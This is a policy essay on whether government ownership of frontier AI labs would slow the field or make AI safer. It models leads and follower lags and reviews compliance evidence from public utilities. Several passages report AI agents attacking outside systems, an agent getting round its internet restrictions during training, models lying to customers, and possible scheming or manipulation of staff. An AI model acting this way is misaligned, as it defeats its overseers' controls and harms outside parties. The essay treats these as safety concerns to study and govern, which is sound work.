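| Project | Against its own dates | Against private developers | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 (Abu Dhabi), May 2025 | No date promised | Level with a similar model three weeks older, by its own tests | None evident |
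| Apertus (Switzerland), September 2025 | On time | About 13 months behind | Later start; wider language goals; fewer experiments |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands), test version February 2026 | About two months late | Over two years' work, against Arcee's half a year | Data permissions, by choice |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU), from February 2025 | Final models not yet due | Test models after a year; DeepSeek reached V3 in 17 months | Allocation of computing time |
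| AI gigafactories (EU), announced February 2025 | Call for bids slipped into 2026 | xAI built a site of that size in 122 days | Law and politics |
| BAAI (Beijing) | No date promised | Left the contest in general chatbots | Change of aims; chip limits |
| Intern-S1 (Shanghai), July 2025 | No date promised | Three months after the private model it builds on | None evident |
| DeepSeek-R1 (private), January 2025 | No date promised | Four months behind OpenAI | Chip limits |
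| Genesis Mission (US), from November 2025 | Demonstration 30 days early; some awards three weeks late | Relies on private models | Annual budgets |
| NIPRGPT (US Air Force), June 2024 to December 2025 | Closed months early | 18 months after ChatGPT; 18 months before GenAI.mil | Security approval of commercial tools |

State-run projects did not all lag private ones of similar size, and their delays had several causes. Public procedure most clearly caused delays through Europe's six-month reviews and the legal preparation for the gigafactories. Nobody involved in these projects named fear of blame as a cause, but officials rarely would, and a shortage of money is a less embarrassing explanation. The last column therefore shows formal obstacles more reliably than timid decisions.

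The table can't show how much state ownership delays development on average. The projects differ in purpose and legal form, several of the comparisons rest on developers' own tests, and DeepSeek and Arcee are famous because they succeeded. None of the state-run developers comes close to a frontier lab's budget. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would start with the company's chips, staff and revenue, unlike any project here.

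## Working out whether a slower state developer slows the whole field

A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would own a frontier lab, so any delay it caused could affect more than its own models. How much it slowed the field would depend on the developers the government didn't own, which would continue at their own pace.

### The first to arrive sets the date

Suppose the leading developer needs T months to reach some level of capability at its present pace. Under state ownership it keeps only a fraction r of that pace, so it needs T/r months. The next developer is g months behind and keeps its pace, so it needs T + g months. The frontier is then delayed by T/r − T or g months, whichever is smaller, so a slower leader can delay the field by at most its lead over the closest follower.

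If a capability level is 24 months away for the leading American labs, a merged project that absorbs them and runs at 75 percent of their pace would need 32 months to reach it. A rival seven months behind the labs would need 31, so the frontier would slip by seven months and the rival would get there one month before the project. At half pace the project would need 48 months, but the frontier would still slip by seven. Once the project is slow enough for the rival to overtake it, more caution sets the project back without slowing anyone else.

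To stay ahead, the project has to keep more than T/(T + g) of its pace, which is 77 percent in this example. The threshold is lower for a level one year away (63 percent) and higher for one four years away (87 percent), because the delay from a slower pace grows over time while the rival's lag stays the same. A project that lost only a tenth of its pace could stay ahead of a rival seven months behind for more than five years.

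If the government took over a single lab, g would be the gap between that lab and the next American company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that this gap is rarely more than a few months. If the gap is three months, the takeover delays the frontier by at most three months. If the lab is not in the lead when the government buys it, the takeover doesn't delay the frontier.

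Amodei applies the same reasoning to deliberate slowdowns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, which he calls pacing. He limited it to the size of the American lead, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian objects that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Judging from policy, she thinks the implicit answer is always a larger one. If a government with a slow state developer felt its lead shrinking, it might start to blame its officials for waiting, and the 75 percent pace would then probably not last until the rival drew level.

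### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates put China's AI six to nine months behind America's. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI's average of about seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American labs often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months. Nine months is the better figure here because the frontier includes unreleased systems. In *America and China*, a Freedom Frequency essay for the Hoover Institution, the writer Dan Wang gives six to nine months. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

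Open models, which anyone can download and run, are a second group of followers, and many of the best come from China. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That average goes back to 2023 and includes American models such as Meta's, so it is a weak guide to the end of 2026. mtslive, in *America First*, says only that the foreign teams lag by months.

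The table reruns the example with each lag. The merged project always arrives after 32 months.

| Closest follower | Lag (months) | Follower arrives (month) | Frontier slips (months) | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, on Epoch's 2025 average | 3 | 27 | 3 | Open model |
| Chinese labs, low estimate | 6 | 30 | 6 | Chinese lab |
| Chinese labs, by public release | 7 | 31 | 7 | Chinese lab |
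| Chinese labs, counting unreleased American models | 9 | 33 | 8 | Merged project, by one month |
| Chinese labs, Amodei's upper figure | 12 | 36 | 8 | Merged project, by four months |

Changing the lag by two months is enough to change who wins, but it barely changes how late the frontier is. In every row except the first, the field loses six to eight months. So the argument that state ownership would slow AI is fairly safe for a merged project that really does run at 75 percent, but much weaker for a takeover of one lab.

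### Followers that depend on the leader

The table assumes that a follower keeps its pace when the leader slows. Chinese labs may not, because some of their progress comes from American work. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. One form is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Followers also buy training data for less a few months after the leaders do, and copy methods the leaders have already tested.

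The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to measure the benefit of distillation. According to ChinaTalk, it estimates that the top American labs have a roughly sixteen-to-one advantage in computing power, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the seven-month lag that Epoch observes.

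If Chinese labs lost that help entirely, they would reach the level in the example after about 37 months, five months behind the merged project, so the frontier would slip by the full eight months. But they would keep what they had already learnt before a slowdown, so they would probably take between 31 and 37 months. The evidence for this estimate is scarce. It includes DeepSeek's published experiments with distillation, and ChinaTalk notes that other attempts vary a good deal.

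Copying American models through distillation is also getting harder for reasons unrelated to ownership. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Customers can still see the steps a model takes when it writes software, and Chinese labs seem to have copied most in that area. If the measures hold, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months, and a slow American project could delay the frontier by more than it could today.

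The effect also depends on the kind of caution. Slow purchasing leaves a state developer with fewer chips, much like the limits on computing power in one of ChinaTalk's two scenarios. According to ChinaTalk, such limits would shrink the American lead but not erase it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. By the Institute for Progress's figures, four doublings of computing power are worth 13 months, so a developer with half the chips it would otherwise have would fall about three months behind.

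In the other scenario, the state developer is slow to approve releases. It would keep training while officials argued over the last model, so its best system would be no worse and rivals would have less to copy. According to ChinaTalk, American labs would probably keep their lead and might extend it. Customers would wait longer for each model, but the frontier might advance almost as fast. Slow approval is also the more likely form of caution, by James Q. Wilson's reasoning about agencies.

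Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives another reason to doubt that a rival would stay in front. He estimates that a leading American lab has about three and a half times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two were equally capable. At 75 percent of its pace, the American lab would still be about 1.4 times as fast. The ratio is rough, and Parrack is arguing that the United States has room to slow down. Wang and Parrack also compare computing power by country (seven to one and nine to one, respectively), while the Institute for Progress compares leading labs, so their figures differ.

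### What a merged project gains

The merged project could, however, run all of its members' chips as one. This would give it more computing power than any lab has now, which should speed it up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs this gain against the likely losses. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The losses it lists are more bureaucracy, less innovation because fewer teams would be trying things, and the chance that China would try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. Forethought calls the net effect unclear and describes the paper as a rough research note.

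Merging labs speeds up research by less than the number of chips suggests, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose three equal labs merge, and research pace is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.4. With three times the computing power, the merged project would move 3^0.4, or about 1.55, times as fast as one lab did. Bureaucracy would have to slow it by more than 36 percent before it became slower than one of the original labs. The merged project would have to lose half its pace to be overtaken by a rival seven months behind.

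With a loss of only a quarter, as in the first example, the project would reach the 24-month level in under 21 months, so the merger would have brought the frontier forward. Parrack's figures imply a power slightly above 0.5, which would make the gain larger.

The Institute for Progress's estimate implies a smaller gain. If four doublings of computing power are worth 13 months of lead, tripling it is worth about five. The project would gain those months once and then continue at the usual pace, with 19 months of work left instead of 24. At 75 percent of that pace, it would need about 25 months, slightly longer than the separate labs. A 21 percent slowdown from bureaucracy would be enough to cancel the gain. The two calculations differ in whether they assume extra chips make a lab permanently faster or move it forward once, and that assumption affects the result more than any plausible figure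 for the bureaucratic slowdown.

Sceptics of pooling reply that the speed of research depends on more than computing power. A lab makes thousands of small decisions about whom to hire and promote, which experiments to run first, how to debug a failed training run, when to clean up old code, and how teams share what they learn. Small differences in these decisions add up, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one. DeepSeek, for example, did far better than Switzerland's Apertus with fewer chip-hours.

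A competitive field also has an advantage that no single manager can reproduce, because the best-run lab sets the frontier and the other labs' mistakes slow only themselves. Suppose three equal labs have managements that make research run at 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 times the average speed. The frontier moves at the first lab's speed. If the labs are merged and the project gets average management, it runs a sixth slower than it would under the best lab's management, even before any public rule applies to it.

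Something similar applies to the choice of technical methods. If three labs each have an independent, even chance of finding a method that works, at least one will succeed seven times in eight, while a project that backs a single method will succeed half the time. The Manhattan Project avoided this problem by funding several methods at once. Forethought notes that teams inside one project could still compete with each other, so a merged project could keep some of this variety if its managers resisted pressure to save money by closing all but one team.

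The table shows how much pace bureaucracy must remove, on each assumption, before the merged project is slower than the separate labs were.

| Assumption about merging three equal labs | Months to the level with no bureaucratic loss | Months with a 25 percent loss | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain from pooling | 24 | 32 | 0 |
| Lasting gain, power of 0.4 | 15.5 | 20.6 | 36% |
| Lasting gain, Parrack's ratio | 13.7 | 18.2 | 43% |
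| Lasting gain, power of 0.4, average management | 18.6 | 24.7 | 23% |
| Single jump of about five months | 19 | 25 | 21% |

All of these estimates probably overstate the gain from merging. Labs already learn from one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so the present pace reflects part of that gain. Labs also differ in size, and the largest would gain less than a factor of three. The merger would disrupt everybody's work for some time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a project run by the United States and its allies with private companies. It would begin with a pilot, scale up investment depending on the results, and only then fold in the remaining projects. He says building his proposed institutions may take years or decades. The labs would compete as before for most of that time.

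Belfield would pair the project with an agreement to deny advanced chips to states whose regulation doesn't meet an international standard. That would put everyone outside the project further behind, so a slow project could hold the frontier back for longer.

China might respond by merging its own labs, which Forethought thinks it could do faster and more efficiently than the United States could. In the example, the Chinese rival has 31 months of work left. If three Chinese labs pooled their chips and gained the same factor of 1.55, they would finish in 20 months, just before an American project that had lost a quarter of its pace. Both would finish more than three months earlier than anyone would have without the mergers. If the Chinese project also lost a quarter of its pace, it would need almost 27 months, but the American project would still finish more than three months early. A merger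 can therefore speed up the field even if it is as bureaucratic as its critics predict.

### Private labs stopped work too

The comparison also needs a realistic private lab, and in 2026 the leading ones did not run at full speed.

OpenAI stopped work several times after its agents attacked outside systems. On 18 August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September statement, *Path to Astra*. In late September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, it announced a wider pause covering training and testing of its most capable models with tools. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task. Parrack estimates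 that OpenAI lost weeks to months in total from the forced pauses and the cancelled release.

OpenAI fell only slightly behind its plan. By December it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and customers had waited perhaps two months longer than OpenAI intended. The newsletter writer Zvi called Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, though he found it less useful than its predecessors in many ways.

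Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. The delay did not follow a particular incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for going slower. He said he would extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety and security.

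Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic held back the general release of some advanced models, but it had announced two others, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

A six-week pause should count as a delay for a private developer, just as it would for a state one. If the 24 months in the example assumed uninterrupted work, a lab that lost six weeks a year would need about 27. A merged project that took 32 months would then trail it by five months instead of eight. The gap shrinks only if the state developer's 75 percent speed already includes such pauses. If officials would stop for the same incidents and then add their own procedures, the gap would stay as wide as before.

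Anthropic has also given itself an approval point. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help build a more capable one (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) tests these waits in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days.

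Results from one model of how AI progress might speed up suggest that a state developer whose officials took two months to clear each new AI model for internal use would reach superintelligence about four months later, provided it could use the old one in the meantime. The delay is longer than a single two-month wait, presumably because each new generation has to wait again. It is still short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Other assumptions could change the result a good deal.

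None of these private delays held back the frontier by more than the gap to the next lab. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." But Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If he is right, a leader that slows down also relieves some of the pressure on its rivals, and the field might lose more time than the gap to the next developer.

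### The pressure to go faster

Private owners also bring pressures, and Anthropic's grew during the year. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest offering on record, according to WPXI. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that the company entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. They conclude that this capital "bets on speed". A company that has promised to pay for chips years ahead needs the revenue that better models bring. If training is delayed, though, Anthropic can still use those chips to serve customers.

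The evidence that investors punish caution is thin. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day that Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the announcement. Anthropic had also already disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had put off a new model "for more than a month", and had warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. Investors who read the prospectus had priced in some of the delay before they bought.

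Tech Trenches also argues that outsiders can't check the pause, because only Anthropic knew the original date and Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. The blog accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A public laboratory's delays would be easier to find, because they would show up in budgets, tenders and audits. Comparisons that rely on published records will therefore tend to make the state look slower than it is.

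Anthropic's pace rose despite its caution. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. A state developer that inherited that pace and lost a quarter of it would still improve its models about one and a half times as fast as Anthropic did in 2025.

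State and private developers would probably differ most in how quickly they restart after a pause. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that it was on hold. After a public failure, the director of a state laboratory would need someone to sign off on the restart, and whoever signed would be blamed if there were a second failure. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority shut down its reactors over safety in 1985 and ran none of them again until 1988. The regulator would have made a private utility wait too, and reactors are harder to repair than training software. Still, a pause that lasts a few weeks at a private lab could last much longer at a state one if its officials had more to lose from restarting than from waiting.

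## Deciding whether the delay would make AI safer

Whether a longer pause at a state laboratory would make AI safer depends on why the work stopped. Targeted delay means stopping particular work to deal with a particular danger, as when a test suggests that a model is deceiving its developers and they stop training it to find out why. Untargeted delay has causes unrelated to danger, such as a late budget or a slow chip contract. Public rules mostly cause untargeted delay. Purchasing rules, for instance, hold up contracts for dangerous and harmless goods alike.

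### Telling the two kinds apart

A delay is targeted if it stops the dangerous work while safety research continues, and if the person who orders it has seen the evidence and can lift it once the danger has passed. An untargeted delay is one that nobody ordered for the sake of safety. It still helps if it slows model-building more than it slows safety research.

| Delay | Work that stops | Who decides | Safety research meanwhile |
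|---|---|---|---|
| Late contract for a cluster | Large training runs and large safety experiments | Nobody in particular | Continues on the old chips |
| Late spending bill | New projects of every kind | Congress, for unrelated reasons | Existing projects continue; new ones wait |
| Hiring freeze | Work in any team with vacancies | The President | Suffers most if the safety team is new |
| Slow approval of a release | Sales and public use | Officials who would take the blame for an accident | Continues, but outsiders wait for access |
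| Halt after a warning sign | The suspect model or training run | Staff who saw the evidence, then their seniors | Continues, and investigates the warning |

It is hard to say whether slow approval of releases would make AI safer. An official might hold back a model for fear of an accident, but some dangers arise long before release, as when OpenAI's agent got round its internet restrictions during training. A state developer that was strict about releases but lax in its own laboratory would do little to prevent these earlier dangers.

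Whether the delay would make AI safer depends heavily on what happens to safety research, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose again that a lab is 24 months from some level of capability, and that we measure safety research in months of work at full pace.

| Developer | Months to the level | Safety research done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at full pace | 24 | 24 |
| Everything at 75 percent | 32 | 24 |
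| Model-building at 75 percent, safety research at 50 percent | 32 | 16 |
| Model-building at 75 percent, safety research at full pace | 32 | 32 |
| Full pace, with a three-month halt in which safety research doubles | 27 | 30 |

If the rules slow everything equally, the project arrives eight months late with no more safety research than it would have had without the delay. If they slow safety research more than model-building, the delay does harm. These calculations leave out researchers in universities and non-profits, who would gain time from any delay to the frontier. They also count all safety research equally, although work on the newest models is probably worth more.

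Untargeted delay also uses up the lead that would let a project halt deliberately without being overtaken. If red tape slowed a merged project to 75 percent of its pace, it would finish only one month ahead of a rival that had been nine months behind, so it could halt for only one month. At full pace it could halt for nine months.

### The exchange over Forethought's note

Davidson and Hadshar posted their Forethought note on merging Western labs to the forum LessWrong in December 2024 and debated it in the comments. One commenter objected that they had missed the most important consideration, that centralisation "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress". Another participant credited this view to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher.

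Tom Davidson read the comment as an argument for merging because slower progress would leave more time to solve alignment, though the comment had not said so. He replied that he did not favour bureaucracy that slows work and reduces competence "in a non-targeted way", because he expects good judgement about which safety work to do first to matter a great deal. He still called the other position reasonable.

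The disagreement depends on what a competent developer would do. Elsewhere in the thread, Davidson wrote that a highly competent and responsible project could probably find a way to use AI systems to solve alignment safely. Bureaucracy would hinder such a project. But anyone who expects the developer to ignore the danger has a reason to prefer a less competent one, provided that no better-run rival is close behind.

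The thread's example of centralisation slowing a field is fusion research. On this account, many small projects learned quickly in the 1960s, until one faction won most of the government money for ever larger tokamaks, a single type of reactor. Other commenters answered that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics. If centralisation did slow fusion, it did so because funders stopped paying for other designs. A merged AI project that did the same would probably drop alternative approaches to safety too, so the example is a poor argument for slowing AI this way.

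Another commenter argued for targeted delay. If researchers in a single project saw early signs of scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers, they would be better placed to study the problem before going further. The commenter accepted that strong oversight of several labs might achieve something similar, but thought this would be much harder if most technical staff stayed at the labs instead of joining the overseers.

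Davidson and Hadshar's note gives a reason to doubt that the delay would make AI safer. They think a government that merges the labs to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down during the crucial period between AI that matches people and AI that far exceeds them, even with a larger lead. One participant pointed out that a government might instead merge labs to make the technology safe. The reply was that this seemed a lot less likely, given how much talk of beating China there already was. Hegseth's instructions to put speed first have since strengthened that reply.

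A merger might also reduce risk without any delay. One commenter compared each attempt to build highly capable AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If five labs each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23 percent. Davidson replied that one responsible lab could also help everyone, for example by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training methods lead models to seek power. He later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

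### Public owners and safety rules

A slow public owner might still be more careful than a private one. The best data come from publicly and privately owned facilities that do the same job.

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private compliance with two American environmental laws. They examined about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. After controlling for size, local incomes, state, year and other factors, they found that public owners broke the rules more often on every measure. The table shows their estimates beside the relative gaps from a shorter summary, Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*.

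| Measure | Average for all owners | Extra for public owners | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules in a year | 11 percent of facilities | About 1 percentage point | 9% |
| Serious breach of air rules in a year | 5 percent of facilities | About 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Breaches of water health standards | 0.15 per utility a year | 0.02 | 14% |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 0.69 per utility a year | 0.18 | 29% |

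The differences in air pollution are small in absolute terms. The widest gap is in testing and reporting, where managers have the most control. This counts against the expectation that public managers at least follow procedure. The police chiefs James Q. Wilson described feared breaches that had an identifiable victim, and a missed water sample doesn't have one.

When facilities broke the air rules, regulators were also 20 percent less likely to fine public ones than private ones. Konisky and Teodoro argue that a public manager needs political support to fund compliance, while a private firm can more easily pass the cost on to customers. Fining a public agency also takes money from the people the regulator serves, and regulators can't credibly threaten to close the Navy. Some agencies can get the law changed instead of complying. After the Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court over its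 Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam from the environmental rules that had blocked it.

Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec's earlier study of water systems found little difference between public and private owners. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's own analysis contains several differences. Only about 3 percent of the public facilities in their data were federal, and most belonged to local bodies, so the percentages are weak evidence about a national AI laboratory. The argument about enforcement applies better to AI. If Congress required safety tests before large training runs, a regulator would probably find it harder to punish a national AI project than OpenAI.

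From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of American nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked this change, and the concentration of reactors in fewer companies, to a rise of about 10 percent in operating performance. Most of the gain came from reactors spending less time shut down.

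An owner could get that result by skimping on maintenance, so in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman checked the safety records. She compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at the others, and found that safety improved after the sales. In *Despite previous worries* (2014), an article for the London School of Economics, she wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

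These studies mainly compare owners whose prices were regulated with owners who earned money only when their reactors ran. Most of the sellers were already private, although the studies are often read as a test of public against private ownership. In American usage, a "public utility" is a company that serves the public, and shareholders owned most of them. The New York Power Authority, a state body, sold two reactors to a private company in 2000, but that is too few to learn much from.

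Hausman's explanation is that plant managers in a competitive market gain from avoiding safety incidents. A fault that shuts down a reactor costs its owner income, so the same good management can produce more electricity and fewer incidents. Private AI labs have some of that incentive, since OpenAI lost weeks of training to its own incidents in 2026. But a reactor makes the same product every day, while a lab that works faster sooner reaches systems that nobody has handled before. Every reactor also remained under a federal regulator that could shut it down, whoever owned it, and American AI labs have no equivalent.

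### Safety work under public rules

The rules that slow model-building also apply to the safety team, and they may slow it more. A developer can order its next cluster early, but it can't plan its response to a surprising test result in advance. If that response needs new specialists, it has to wait for federal hiring. Classified work also requires security clearances, which foreign citizens, including many AI researchers, normally can't get. If the response needs a new programme during a temporary budget, the ban on new starts may apply.

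Outside testing would be slower too. METR could study Anthropic from the inside because the company agreed. At a classified laboratory, its testers would first need clearances, a contract and access to an authorised computer system, and officials would decide how much they could publish.

Bad news also has to pass through people with a reason to stop it. If a report of a dangerous result must go through four managers who each have an 80 percent chance of forwarding it, it has only about a 41 percent chance of reaching the top. Governments can avoid this by building a direct channel. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half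 hours to less than one hour.

Secrecy can stop people learning from failures. Macmillan withheld the full report on the Windscale fire. In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in a military experiment, and American officials kept it secret from people living downwind until 1986. Private labs hide things too, but an employee who tells a reporter usually risks a job or a lawsuit, while one on a classified project could go to prison.

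Ordinary under-reporting can also make public owners' records look better than they are. A 2011 audit by the Government Accountability Office found that states did not report all breaches of the drinking-water law to the federal regulator. Konisky and Teodoro think that any bias in those records would tend to hide breaches by public utilities, so the true gap between public and private utilities may be wider than the one they measured.

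### Stopping for cause

A state owner could remove commercial pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A government that merged the labs into one project could set one list of thresholds for halting work without worrying that another American lab would ignore them. But if it bought one lab and left the others running, that lab would still have competitors, and the minister in charge might fear them as much as investors had.

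The competition also has some benefits that a merged project would lose. Davidson and Hadshar note that rival labs have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. A commenter doubted that these incentives had achieved much, and observed that customers had kept using capable models that plainly lied to them.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design makes it easy to halt work and hard to resume it. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The instruction would go through only one other person, a senior colleague on duty, who would carry it out. The project would keep this colleague away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams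 within the hour. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would decide whether training could resume.

She accepts that someone could use this power for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff ask for a halt and reviewers answer quickly. Staff staying silent may be a more common problem than sabotage. Fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using official channels for dissent. She proposes a process modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. A representative could speak for the employee, who would remain anonymous and could appeal.

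The board would also control four checkpoints for each model: before the main training run, after it, before internal use, and before giving the model wider access to data or systems. At each one, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. If each review took two weeks and work stopped meanwhile, each model would be delayed by eight weeks. This would be targeted delay if the board examined the evidence, but red tape if it routinely approved models without doing so.

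To keep safety research moving while other work waited, a state project would need other protections, which would cost little compared with a computing cluster. Congress could exempt safety staff from the ordinary hiring process, give them a reserve fund that doesn't expire with the annual budget, and set aside chips that nobody could divert to training the next model. It could also give outside testers standing contracts and clearances before anything went wrong.

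The hardest case is a board that keeps refusing approval. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that developers may be able to train very advanced models before they can make convincing safety cases for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would then have to accept a halt with no known end. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the President order a halt without anyone's consent. The law founding the project would also have to bar the President from ordering a restart.
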